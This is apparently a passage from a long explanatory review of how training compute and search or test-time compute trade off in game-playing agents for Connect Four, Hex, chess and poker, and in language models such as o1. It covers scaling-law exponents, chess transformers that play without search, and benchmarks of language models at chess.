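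Attempts to train larger networks for Go and chess have had mixed results. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes Go agents built on vision transformers, a newer type of network. Larger ones reached higher ratings in self-play but soon stopped improving. The researchers got still higher ratings by training the same kind of network on KataGo's games, so the limit was not the network's capacity. In chess, Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, started with a small network and successfully switched to a medium one with 6.3 million parameters. In a limited trial, a third, larger network only equalled the medium one. Both results show that a larger network may not achieve the gain the size law predicts, but neither refutes the law, which assumes that training goes smoothly.

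DeepMind also had good reason to keep its networks small, because a larger network evaluates fewer positions in the time available for a move. When Neumann and Gros gave all their fully trained Connect Four agents the same compute per move, ratings still rose with size among the smaller networks, but the largest ones fell below the trend. With more compute per move, the trend held up to larger network sizes.

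Braun measured this trade in chess by training a compact network, with about a thirteenth of the parameters, on a larger network's stored games.

| Searches per move, compact network | Searches per move, larger network | Rating of compact network relative to larger one |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | −291 |
| 186 (measured speed advantage) | 64 | −166 |
| 850 (equal arithmetic) | 64 | about equal |

The two networks played equally well for the same amount of arithmetic. But the compact one could search only about three times as many positions in the same time, because much of the work in a search happens outside the network. Counting operations can therefore make small networks look better than they are on a real machine.

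### Why Hex agents gained more from compute

The compute exponent of 0.55 for Connect Four and Pentago is less than half the 1.3 that Neumann and Gros derived from Jones's Hex data. With twice its opponent's compute, an agent scores 0.59 in Connect Four or Pentago and 0.71 in Hex. A 400-point lead takes about 66 times the opponent's compute in Connect Four or Pentago and about 6 times in Hex. Fogelson and colleagues correctly cite all three games as examples of strength growing as a power of compute, but the compute needed for that lead differs by a factor of 11.

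Neumann and Gros write that the reason is unclear. They suggest that it could be the games themselves or the choice of networks. The training settings also differed:

| | Neumann and Gros | Jones |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | fixed | 1 to 8 |
| Neurons per layer | 4 to 256 | 1 to 1,024 |
| Simulations per move | 300 | 64 |
| Exploration constant | 2 | 1/16 |
| Positions per update | 1,024 | about 32,000 |
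| Settings | mostly defaults | adapted to small networks |

An inefficient setting can explain the gap in exponents only if it does more harm at large budgets than at small ones. Suppose 64 simulations would have done as well as 300, so that the agents wasted about four fifths of their compute at every budget. That would shift the whole line to the right without changing its slope, which is the exponent.

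Fixing the number of layers could have this effect, because too few layers may hold back large networks more than small ones. Fixing the number of simulations could too, if the best number changes with the training budget. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested AlphaZero on 9×9 Go with 2 to 64 simulations per move and found that about 8 made the best use of a fixed training budget, since more search per move meant fewer network updates. But the largest budget in that test was only four times the smallest, too narrow a range to show whether the best number shifts.

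The choice of game may also matter. Draws shrink rating differences in Connect Four and Pentago, and Hex has no draws. In Oware, the same code and almost the same settings gave an exponent of only 0.37, but that figure is unreliable because the largest Oware networks trained badly. Picking the luckiest runs probably doesn't explain the gap, because Neumann and Gros got nearly the same exponents when they averaged over the six runs of each network size.

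Nobody has tested these explanations by changing one factor at a time. Running Jones's code on Connect Four would show how much of the gap comes from the game. Liu and colleagues derive an exponent of 1 for independent random attempts. The existing results rule out that exponent as universal, because Hex agents gained more from extra compute than such attempts would, and Connect Four agents gained less.

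### Similar slopes for different quantities

The gain of 220 points per tenfold increase in training compute is similar in size to the 242 points that Thompson and colleagues found for chess hardware, but it measures something different. The chess figure reflects the hardware that programs used during play and includes gains from better software.

The slopes of 220 and 242 don't give a valid exchange rate between training and search, because they come from different games and rating pools, and most of the chess programs had no training at all. Raising ten to the power of 220/242 gives about 8, but this doesn't show that ten times the training could replace 8 times the search.

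*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, from Google DeepMind in 2026, reports similar slopes for the single-player video games Starpilot and Craftax, at 241 and 224 points per tenfold increase in training compute. The agents used no tree search. Their ratings come from simulated matches, so the slope depends partly on how much luck affects a score. The agreement with Connect Four may well be a coincidence.

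In that study, the researchers tested their laws by fitting them to runs of up to 10^17 operations and then training at ten times that budget. The predicted network size was 31 percent too large in Starpilot and 3 percent too large in Craftax, and the predicted ratings were off by about 40 points. They also used the laws to choose one configuration per game for training at 10^19 operations, and both agents finished about 80 points below the forecast. In Craftax, networks of the predicted size gained only about 123 points between 10^18 and 10^19 operations, instead of 224, so the trend may already be flattening.

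The best network size grew more slowly than in Connect Four, with exponents of 0.44 and 0.43. With a hundred times more compute, the best network is about 7 times larger under this law and about 18 times larger under Neumann and Gros's. The Google DeepMind researchers measured size by the compute needed per frame, which avoids comparing parameter counts across different types of network.

### How often positions recur

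None of these laws explains why strength should follow a power of network size. Prediction error on a test set, the usual measure for language models, did little to explain it. When Neumann and Gros tested their Connect Four networks on positions from random games, the error in predicting the winner was almost the same for all network sizes, even though larger networks were much stronger players.

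In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, they looked instead at the positions that agents actually reach. Zipf's law, first observed in language, says that the n-th most common word appears about 1/n times as often as the most common one. Positions in the agents' games followed the same pattern:

frequency ∝ 1/n^z

The exponent z ranged from about 0.75 to 1.05 across Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers, and varied very little between agents playing the same game.

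The branching of the game tree explains most of this. If players choose at random among 10 moves each turn, and no two sequences lead to the same position, there are 10 possible positions after one move, each occurring in a tenth of all games. After two moves there are 100, each occurring in a hundredth of all games. So the 100th most common position occurs in one game in 100, and the 10,000th in one in 10,000. The frequencies in this example fall in steps, but in real games the rules and players' uneven choices smooth the steps into a line. Human players' chess and Go openings show a similar pattern.

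In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that language models learn separate skills, starting with the most frequently needed, and that each skill takes up a fixed amount of capacity. A network twice as large would then learn twice as many skills, but the additional ones would be needed less often. If the frequencies follow Zipf's law, the network's error falls as a power of its size.

The Connect Four agents partly fit this theory. Their errors grew steadily as positions became rarer. The theory also predicts a sharp step in error between learned and unlearned skills, but none appeared, perhaps because positions that look alike require the same skills.

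This order of learning is surprising because the common positions come early in the game and are the hardest to solve. The time a solver needs falls exponentially with a position's rank. Networks are therefore most accurate in the positions that take longest to search, while a search can quickly handle the late positions where they are least accurate. This may help explain why training and search complement each other so well in AlphaZero.

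The theory doesn't yield the measured exponents, though. In the version that Neumann and Gros use, errors shrink as 1/N^(z−1), which requires z to be greater than 1, but most of the z values they measured are below 1. In addition, the formula predicts errors, while the exponent of 0.88 describes playing strength, and no one has a formula that connects the two.

Neumann and Gros also tried to change the exponent directly by varying the temperature, a setting that controls how often an agent plays a move other than its top-ranked one. At low temperatures, agents repeated popular games more often, so the frequencies of the less common positions fell more steeply with rank. The exponent for network size changed too, even in a range where the temperature had no effect on how often agents chose a best move. They conclude that the distribution of positions affects the scaling law. But they changed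 the temperature only in the rating games, after training had ended, so the test doesn't show that Zipf's law in the training games produces the power law. It does show that the measured exponent depends on how the rating games are played, which is another reason for caution when comparing it with Hex.

### Games in which larger networks got worse

In Oware and checkers, ratings rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Oware agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play was not the limit. A larger network can represent anything a smaller one can, so the decline must come from training.

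Neumann and Gros first suspected that the problem came from how their code represented the Oware board, as a list of seed counts instead of the yes-or-no grid used for the other games. In a toy game with similar inputs, large networks trained without trouble once a new version of the agent had to beat the old one before it could generate training games. AlphaGo Zero had used this test, but the code for the Oware agents did not.

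Their later paper proposes an explanation that also covers checkers. In Connect Four and Pentago, players only add pieces, so the number of possible positions keeps growing and late positions rarely recur. In Oware and checkers, players remove pieces until few are left. Two kings on a checkers board, for example, have only 992 possible arrangements. Many games therefore end in the same few positions, which become some of the most common in the training data even though a short search is enough to play them well.

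In Oware, late positions make up more than 80 percent of the positions from about rank 164 on. Small networks predicted early positions well and late ones badly, while the largest networks did the opposite. During training, the largest networks' predictions for early positions first improved and then got worse, while their predictions for late positions kept improving.

The likely reason is that the correct answers for early positions change during training. An opening that is drawn between weak players may be won between strong ones, but a position two moves from the end has the same result at any level. A large network that has fitted thousands of these stable endings may have trouble relearning the openings. This is still a hypothesis, because the evidence is weaker for checkers, where late positions become dominant more gradually, and the analysis leaves out the majority of positions,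 which occurred only once. Neumann and Gros warn that simply removing late positions from training would not solve the problem.

They argue that chess and Go don't have this kind of tree, because a game of Go ends with a crowded board and checkmate can happen while many pieces remain. If they are right, the decline in Oware is no reason to expect larger networks to fail in those games.

Craftax had a temporary reversal with a different cause. According to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 operations, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and was ahead again at 10^15. At the middle budget, agents had stopped fighting enemies and were learning to enter a dungeon, which earned more. The researchers suggest that an agent replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more of the game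 for the same compute. A developer with results from only the two lower budgets would have chosen the smaller network for larger runs.

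## Chess transformers with and without search, 2024 to 2026

Transformers are the type of neural network used in language models. They split their input into small pieces, called tokens, and let each piece draw on information from the others. Since 2024, researchers have trained transformers that play strong chess without a search tree and measured how much search improves their play. These experiments test how far training can replace search, although search produced most of the training data.

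### Ten million games with Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained networks to predict Stockfish's evaluations. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second evaluating each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion examples, each containing a position, a move and Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning with that move.

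The network runs once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted winning chance. It never examines the opponent's replies. The researchers rated three sizes of network in a tournament with other programs. Each pair played 400 games, and the ratings have margins of error of 15 to 25 points.

| Player | Search | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | none | 2025 |
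| Transformer, 136 million parameters | none | 2259 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | none | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, policy only | none | 1777 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 |
| Leela, policy only | none | 2292 |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16 | 0.05 seconds per legal move | 2711 |

The largest transformer is 412 points weaker than the version of Stockfish that labelled its data, so it would score about 9 percent against it. Ruoss and colleagues base their claim of grandmaster strength on 174 blitz games against humans on Lichess, in which the network earned a rating of 2895, compared with 2299 against bots. They suggest that the ratings differ because humans resign lost positions where bots play on, bots punish tactical mistakes more reliably, and the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.

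The tournament rating rose by 274 points as the networks grew from 9 million to 270 million parameters, or about 185 points per tenfold increase in size. All three networks trained on the same number of examples, so training compute also grew about thirtyfold, as did the compute for each move. The last doubling in size added 40 points, compared with an average of 60 for earlier doublings, but the margins of error are too wide to show that the gain was shrinking.

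Larger networks also overfit when they had too little data, meaning that they kept improving on the training examples while getting worse on new ones. Networks with 7 million or more parameters began to overfit when trained on 10,000 games, but not when trained on 100,000. Accuracy on chess puzzles kept rising up to a million games.

### The search in the training data

Labelling the data took about 24 years of Stockfish time on a single processor, at a twentieth of a second per example. The same version of Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds to choose a move in a game, so the network would have to play roughly 500 million moves before the search time it saved equalled the labelling time. That number of moves would be higher if the network were compared with a Stockfish setting that only matched its rating of 2299, because that setting would be much faster.

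"Without search" therefore describes the network's play, not its training, and even the play had one exception. Because the network sometimes played aimlessly in winning positions, Stockfish chose among its top five moves when the network gave all five winning chances above 99 percent and Stockfish's evaluation agreed.

In experiments with a smaller network, extra Stockfish time helped when it was used to produce more labels, but not when it was used to search longer for each label. Giving Stockfish ten times as long per label made no clear difference, with puzzle accuracy at 84.0 percent before and 83.3 percent after. Labelling every legal move instead of just every position took about 30 times as much Stockfish time and made the network 235 points stronger, or about 160 points per tenfold increase in labelling time. This advantage disappeared when the two methods were compared on equal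 numbers of examples.

Leela's networks learn from tree search, as AlphaZero's did. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) confirms this for Leela's released transformer. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) explains that T82, the older Leela network in the table, learned from searches run by an earlier model. It also found evidence that T82 takes future moves into account within a single run of the network. T82 is a transformer, although Ruoss and colleagues describe it as convolutional.

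In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained a network with 243 million parameters on 500 million games played by an older network of about 100 million parameters, which searched 600 nodes per move. Learning from a position takes roughly as much compute as running a network three times. From these figures, and allowing for the difference in network size, producing a training position took an estimated 80 times as much compute as learning from it once. The games can be reused to train other networks, which reduces the compute spent on search per network trained.

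### Compute per move without search

A network that plays without search can still use a lot of compute on each move. The largest transformer of Ruoss and colleagues needs 427 billion operations per move, by Monroe and Chalmers' figures, because it is large and runs once for every legal move. AlphaZero's network needs 1.77 billion operations to evaluate a position, so it could search about 240 nodes with the same compute. If AlphaZero's rating rises linearly with the logarithm of its node count, it would play at about 2410 with that search, some 110 points above the transformer.

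Monroe and Chalmers found that a better design could save much of this compute. Their networks treat each square as a token and learn how squares relate to one another, so a bishop's square can attend to distant squares on the same diagonal. Monroe and Chalmers anchored their ratings to the 270-million-parameter transformer's rating of 2299.

| Network | Positions evaluated per move | Operations per move | Rating |
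|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million parameters | 1 | 0.2 billion | 2105 |
| 243 million parameters | 1 | 12.8 billion | 2347 |
| 243 million parameters | about 20 | 256 billion | 2385 |

With a single evaluation per move, the larger network was 48 points stronger than the 270-million-parameter transformer while using about a thirty-third of the compute. Evaluating the position after every legal move took 20 times as much compute and added only 38 points.

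A tree search makes better use of extra evaluations than evaluating every legal move once. In the tournament of Ruoss and colleagues, Leela gained 126 Elo points over its policy alone by evaluating every legal move once, and 566 points over its policy alone with 400 simulations of tree search. The gain from tree search works out to 218 points per tenfold increase in nodes for Leela and 266 for AlphaZero.

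Training still replaced some search. Leela's policy network reaches 2292 Elo by running once per move, while AlphaZero would need about 90 simulations per move to match it, based on its trend line. Leela's network also has a newer design, so we can't attribute the whole reduction in search to extra training compute.

Leela's networks have improved further since T82. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), its 191-million-parameter BT4 network won all five games against a human rated above 2100, running once per move. Five wins are weak evidence, because a player only 35 points stronger than the opponent would win all five about one time in twenty. Wizwand's *Chess Playing Strength on Chess Tournament 200 games per pair (test)*, a second-hand list of benchmark results, gives a network called Leela-CF a rating of 2374 for its policy alone, on a scale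 where the 270-million-parameter transformer again has 2299.

Better networks also help when Leela searches. *Chessformer* (2026), which introduced Leela-CF, reports that Leela used networks of this design to win several elite tournaments in which Stockfish also played.

### Search run by an outside program

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of adding search to a transformer. The model, MAV, has 2.7 billion parameters and the same architecture as Google's Gemini language models, but trained only on games written as text. In one run, it can work out the position after a move, list the legal moves and estimate the chance of winning with each.

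In external search, an ordinary program runs Monte Carlo tree search and calls MAV once for each new node. In chess, MAV also tracks the board and the rules during the search. The table gives ratings from the researchers' own tournaments, with a separate scale for each game. A basic search with random playouts has a rating of zero.

| Simulations per move | Chess | Connect Four | Hex | Average time per search |
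|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1367 | 98 | 713 | – |
| 100 | 1435 | 342 | 884 | 40 seconds |
| 250 | 1542 | 428 | 1002 | 114 seconds |
| 500 | 1592 | 445 | 1048 | 187 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1633 | 499 | – | 378 seconds |
| 2,000 | 1707 | – | – | 729 seconds |

The chess rating rose by 272 points between 100 and 2,000 simulations, with no sign of levelling off. That is about 209 points per tenfold increase, close to Leela's gain. The first 100 simulations added only 68 points, perhaps partly because the program ran simulations in batches of 16, so each started without the results of the others in its batch. In the researchers' tests, the program always played better with smaller batches.

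The researchers also converted the chess ratings to the scale of CCRL's blitz list, where MAV's rating is 2923 without search and 3209 with 2,000 simulations. They warn that the second figure isn't accurate, since MAV then takes 12 minutes per move, which is too slow for blitz.

Without search, MAV was no stronger than the 270-million-parameter transformer (1367 against 1370), despite having ten times as many parameters. More search also went into labelling its training data, which included 3.1 billion chess positions, each analysed by Stockfish for at least a second, or nearly 100 years in total. But MAV has to do more with its parameters, because it plays four games, evaluates all legal moves in one run and finishes won games without Stockfish's help.

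Schultz and colleagues also trained a model with 1 billion parameters, which allows a rough comparison of training and search within one pool. MAV used about 4.3 times as much training compute as this smaller model and was 58 points stronger when neither searched. If the smaller model gained as much from search as MAV did, it could make up the difference with 1.9 times as many nodes at MAV's slope above 100 simulations, or 3.7 times as many at its average slope from one run to 2,000. Each run of MAV takes about 2.7 times as much compute as a run of the smaller model, so MAV might save little or no compute per move at equal strength. In Jones's Hex experiment, 4.3 times the training compute replaced about 5.6 times the search compute. The chess estimate is based on only two models, so it is too uncertain to use for converting between training and search compute.

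### Search written out in the model's own text

For internal search, Schultz and colleagues trained MAV to write out a search tree as text and then choose a move in a single run. The prompt sets the tree's depth and breadth. With a breadth of 4 and a depth of 2, the model evaluates the current position, expands its best four moves, and then expands the best four replies to each, up to 21 positions in total. It then passes the values back up the tree, as a classical chess program does.

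The researchers used Stockfish's evaluations to build the trees for the training examples, so this method also depends on search during training. The trained model produced a tree of the requested shape in 99.6 percent of 5,980 positions. In one example, it first ranked a queen move to d6 highest, then found the only winning move after looking one step further.

Playing strength rose with the number of tokens in the written tree. Schultz and colleagues report the ratings only in a chart. They stopped games once either side had a decisive advantage, because this version of the model also tended to wander in won positions, so the ratings don't measure whether it can finish a won game. The trees were also much smaller than those in the external search, so the experiment doesn't show whether playing strength would keep rising if the written trees grew to hundreds of positions.

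### How general language models play

General language models play chess far less reliably than MAV, though MAV can't hold a conversation. Chess was a small part of their training, and they have to work out the position and the rules from text. They often fail at this before their chess skill matters. MAV's chosen move was legal in 99.9 percent of puzzle positions and 99.6 percent of randomly generated ones.

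In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 language models play 30 games each against an opponent that moves at random. Models could retrieve the current board and a list of legal moves. A model lost if it gave three invalid responses in a row or took ten steps without making a move.

| Average result against a random player | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
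| Won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Drew | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Lost by failing to follow instructions | 24.4% | 71.9% |
| Lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |

The third row counts games instead of moves, and it includes other invalid responses as well as illegal moves. Even a low failure rate per move adds up over a game, so a model that fails on 1 percent of its moves will fail in about a third of 40-move games.

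The strongest models also played the engine Dragon 1, whose skill levels have approximate Chess.com ratings. OpenAI's o3 reached a rating of 758 at its low reasoning setting, slightly above the site's average.

o3 received a much higher rating in another test. In August 2025, it won a chess tournament for eight language models held by Kaggle, Google's data science platform. Chessdom, a chess news site, reports an estimated human rating of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for the runner-up, xAI's Grok 4. These ratings came from a larger set of games than the tournament itself. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* had announced more than a hundred matches per pair of models for this set, but the organizers later put the number at more than 40.

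The two ratings for o3 differ by 928 points. The tests used different opponents, prompts and rating scales, and possibly different reasoning settings, so neither rating is a reliable measure of the model's strength. In experiments by Ruoss and colleagues, an older model that did not reason at length, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, earned a rating of 1755 against bots on Lichess. It received the full list of moves in standard notation, a format common in published games.

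*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (April 2026) reported that no known language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words, and named o3 as the best reasoning model at chess. By then o3 was a year old, and these ratings don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 play.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Longer reasoning improved play in the tests by Kolasani and colleagues. Increasing reasoning effort from low to medium raised scores against the random player by up to 15 percentage points, and increasing it from low to high raised them by up to 20. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the change from low to medium effort reduced serious blunders from 11.2 to 4.2 percent of moves and increased the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 10.8 to 19.5 percent.

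The gain in rating is harder to estimate. o4-mini scored 73 percent against the random player at low effort and at least 90 percent at high effort, which is a gain of at least 200 points by Elo's formula. But the low-effort score has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and part of the gain may come from following instructions better. The effort settings also don't specify how many tokens a model uses, so these scores alone aren't enough to calculate the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

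*ChessArena* (2025) limited reasoning models to 16,384 tokens and other models to 4,096. Comparing the two groups can't isolate the effect of longer reasoning, because the models also differ in their training.

Running several copies of a model in parallel helped little. Kolasani and colleagues had three or five low-effort copies of o4-mini propose responses, which a medium-effort copy then combined. With three proposals, this setup did slightly better than a single medium-effort model, and with five it did slightly worse.

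Changing the test's format affected scores at least as much as longer reasoning did. When the prompt included the board and the legal moves, so that o4-mini only had to choose a move, its score at low reasoning effort rose from 73 to 97 percent. Removing the option to ask for legal moves lowered the score of xAI's Grok 3 Mini from 62 to 37 percent, but raised o4-mini's to 87 percent.

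## The claim that the trade carries over to language models, 2021 to 2024

In Jones's Hex experiment, ten times the training replaced about 15 times the search. Within four years, researchers were citing that result as evidence about language models. The main link between the Hex result and language models was *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI. It repeated the Hex analysis and presented it alongside four other techniques that trade training compute against inference compute. Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that on most language tasks, using 10 to 100 times the compute per answer could reduce training compute by about a factor of 10. Toby Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) cites both Jones's work and the Epoch AI report for a similar rule of thumb.

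### Five ways to exchange compute

The table gives the widest range over which each technique worked, in orders of magnitude.

| Technique | Tested on | Train-time compute | Test-time compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training data | language | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Pruning | images | about 1 | about 1 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | Hex | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Repeated sampling, unlimited checking | computer code | 3 | 6 |
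| Repeated sampling, ten answers checked | computer code | 1 | 1.45 |
| Chain of thought | – | not measured | not measured |

The first technique is to train a smaller model on more data, which can give the same performance as a larger model. Training compute depends on both the model's size and the amount of data, but the compute for each word the model writes depends only on its size. With about 16 times the training compute, a developer can cut the compute needed to run the model to a fifth. Developers can't use the technique in reverse to save training compute, because they already trained their models with close to the minimum compute for their performance.

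Pruning removes the least important connections from a trained network and trains the rest again. If each round removes 20 percent of the remaining connections, the network shrinks to a tenth of its original size in about ten rounds. Later rounds take less compute because the network is smaller, so the whole process takes only 4.5 times the original training compute.

Villalobos and Atkinson found a less uniform trade in Hex than Jones did. They fitted the rating as the sum of two S-curves, one for training and one for search, so the exchange rate depends on where an agent is on each curve. Ten times the training replaced about 40 times the search for weak agents but only about 5 times for strong ones, and at perfect play the trade disappeared. Jones's figure of 15 lies between the two, so even in Hex it may be an average rather than a constant.

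In chain of thought, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Villalobos and Atkinson found little data on how the benefit grows with compute, and in 2023 users mostly turned the technique either on or off. In hindsight, this was the most important gap in their report, since the reasoning models that followed rely on long chains of thought.

Repeated sampling has by far the widest range, but only if checking an answer takes almost no computing power. The data came from AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that generates many programs for each contest problem. More attempts keep helping if the system may test every program, because one success is enough, but they soon stop helping if it may submit only ten, because it then has to select the programs most likely to work. The six orders of magnitude are also an extrapolation over twice the range of the data. The gains levelled off on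 easier mathematics problems, and Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in the larger figure.

They expected most companies to keep public models cheap to run. If 300 million people each made one query a day and every answer took 1,000 tokens, a year of answers would take about ten times as much compute as training a model the size of GPT-3. They expected companies to keep more capable versions, which think for longer, for internal use or for a few customers. The prediction was only partly right. OpenAI put its first reasoning model into ChatGPT on the day of its announcement, but later charged ten times as much for the version that used the most compute.

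### Brown's argument from poker

Noam Brown came to a similar view by building poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University. In an interview with the AI company Imbue (2023), he noted that language model developers were putting more and more compute into training while the compute used for each answer stayed fixed. Poker researchers had done the same. Brown (2026), in lecture slides titled *RL for LLMs*, recalls that their yearly competition had become a contest of ever larger models. In 2015 his group's program played 80,000 hands against four top professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory bet).

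These poker programs computed a strategy in advance for a simplified game that grouped similar hands into buckets. Using more buckets made the strategy larger and more precise. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) added search during play, so the program could work out a more detailed strategy for the part of the game it had reached.

In chess, a program can search from the current position and ignore everything else, but in poker it can't. Brown and Sandholm explain why with a coin game. Anna sees a coin toss and Ben doesn't. Anna can either sell the coin or let Ben guess how it landed. Selling earns her 50 cents for heads and costs her 50 cents for tails. If Ben guesses, she loses a dollar if he is right and wins one if he is wrong. Ben should guess heads only a quarter of the time, because Anna will usually sell heads. If the two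 sale prices are swapped, he should guess heads three quarters of the time. So Ben's search has to take into account what Anna would have earned by selling, even though she didn't sell.

The next table shows the effect of search in a shortened form of Texas hold'em. It gives each strategy's exploitability, the amount a perfect opponent could win from it, in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Buckets | Without search | With the best search method |
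|---|---|---|
| 200 | 685 | 113 |
| 2,000 | 465 | 83 |
| 20,000 | 346 | 71 |

Using a hundred times as many buckets halved the exploitability, while search cut it to a sixth. In *AI Won't Plateau — if We Give It Time To Think*, a TED talk recorded in October 2024, Brown extrapolated the trend for larger models and estimated that a model would need to be about 100,000 times larger to match the effect of search.

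The table supports a figure of about 100,000, but only for the smallest strategy. Each tenfold increase in buckets cut exploitability by about 29 percent. At that rate, lowering exploitability from 685 to 113 takes about 180,000 times as many buckets, or 36 million. The full game has only 55 million situations for each sequence of bets, so a strategy of that size would hardly simplify it. Starting from 20,000 buckets, 2,800 times as many would give every situation its own bucket. The 100,000 is therefore an extrapolation to nearly the complete game from data that cover only a hundredfold range of bucket counts.

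Search could also make play worse. In another version of the game, with 30,000 buckets, a simpler search method raised exploitability from 41 to 397. That method assumed the opponent had followed the precomputed strategy until the search began, which an opponent need not do.

Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, notes on a later interview with Brown, puts the equivalent increase in model size at 1,000 to 10,000 times. According to the notes, reasoning of this kind became possible only after GPT-4. If so, thinking time can't replace the training a model needs to make use of it.

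### OpenAI's o1 charts

Brown joined OpenAI and worked on o1, the company's first reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) announced the model and plotted its accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, against train-time compute in one chart and test-time compute in another. Accuracy rises fairly steadily in both charts, which show compute on a logarithmic scale. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that such charts can make very expensive progress look good, because each equal step along the horizontal axis multiplies the cost.

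The chart's axes have no values. The spacing of a logarithmic scale can show how many times compute grew, but not where it started, so a reader can't tell how much compute the training axis includes. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that it can't be total training compute, because OpenAI would then have had to train many versions of o1 with unfinished pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text). The axis more likely shows the compute for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practised reasoning. If that stage used 1 percent of total training compute, a tenfold increase in it raises the total by 9 percent. If it used half, the total grows 5.5-fold. The same line on the chart could therefore mean very different exchange rates between training compute and thinking time.

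A reader also can't tell from the charts whether more training or more thinking would reach a given accuracy with less compute. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer* pointed out that a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training but not on every answer, so the two axes probably cover very different amounts of compute. Finally, each chart varies only one kind of compute, while Jones varied both together, so the charts can't show whether a better-trained model gains more or less from thinking longer.

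OpenAI's other results are easier to interpret because they include the number of answers. The table compares the accuracy of a single answer with that of the most common of 64 answers. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model and test | One answer | Most common of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AIME | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview, AIME | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1, AIME | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| o1, GPQA | 77.3% | 78.0% |

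Using 64 times the compute raised o1's score by nine percentage points in mathematics and by less than one in science. o1 reached 93 percent on AIME when a separate scoring model picked from 1,000 answers. GPT-4o scored far lower with 64 answers than either version of o1 did with one. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, since o1 also spent much longer on each answer. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reports that o1 took 70 hours on 400 visual puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes.

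### When thinking beats a larger model

A month before o1's release, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) published a comparison with actual amounts of compute in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They sorted 500 competition mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty by how often their model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

The model could use extra compute in two ways. One was a search in which a second network, called a verifier, scored each step of a solution, and only the most promising partial solutions were kept. The other was for the model to revise its own earlier answers, which required special training. Easy problems gained most from revision. Harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts, since there is little point in revising an attempt that took the wrong approach. By choosing the best method for each level of difficulty,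 Snell and colleagues needed only about a quarter of the compute to match the results of simple repeated sampling.

They then compared this model with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once. To make the comparison fair, they gave both the same total compute for training and use. Let X be the smaller model's training compute and Y the compute for all its answers without extra thinking. A model M times larger needs M × (X + Y). The smaller model can spend the same total by multiplying its compute per answer by k:

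X + k × Y = M × (X + Y)

k = M + (M − 1) × X/Y

Learning from a token takes about three times as much compute as writing one. If R is the number of tokens the model will write divided by the number it was trained on, X/Y is 3/R, and

k = M + 3 × (M − 1)/R

| R | Meaning | Compute per answer for the smaller model (M = 14) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | light use | 258× |
| 0.79 | moderate use | 63× |
| 22 | heavy use | 16× |

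The smaller model can make about 258 attempts at each question with light use but only 16 with heavy use, because the compute left over from its smaller training run is divided among more answers. Snell and colleagues found that the smaller model with extra thinking usually did better on easy and medium questions, or when use was light, while the larger model usually did better on hard questions, or when use was heavy. On the hardest fifth of questions, none of the search methods made much progress, even with 256 attempts.

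By Jones's exchange rate, the smaller model would need about 315 attempts to match the larger one, which is more than any of the three budgets allows. If ten times the training replaces 15 times the compute per answer, then 14 times the training replaces about 22 times, and this is multiplied by 14 because the larger model uses 14 times as much compute for its one answer. Yet on easy questions the smaller model could win with far fewer attempts. On the hardest questions, no number of attempts in the tested range was enough, so a single exchange rate can't describe both cases.

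The comparison somewhat favours the smaller model. Snell and colleagues didn't count the 2,048 attempts used to sort each problem, which is eight times the largest search budget. They also gave the larger model no extra thinking time, though it would presumably have benefited too.

Later studies confirmed that the best method varies. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that a model with 1 billion parameters could surpass one with 405 billion on one set of mathematics problems, but that the best use of compute depends on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight models and found no method that was always best.

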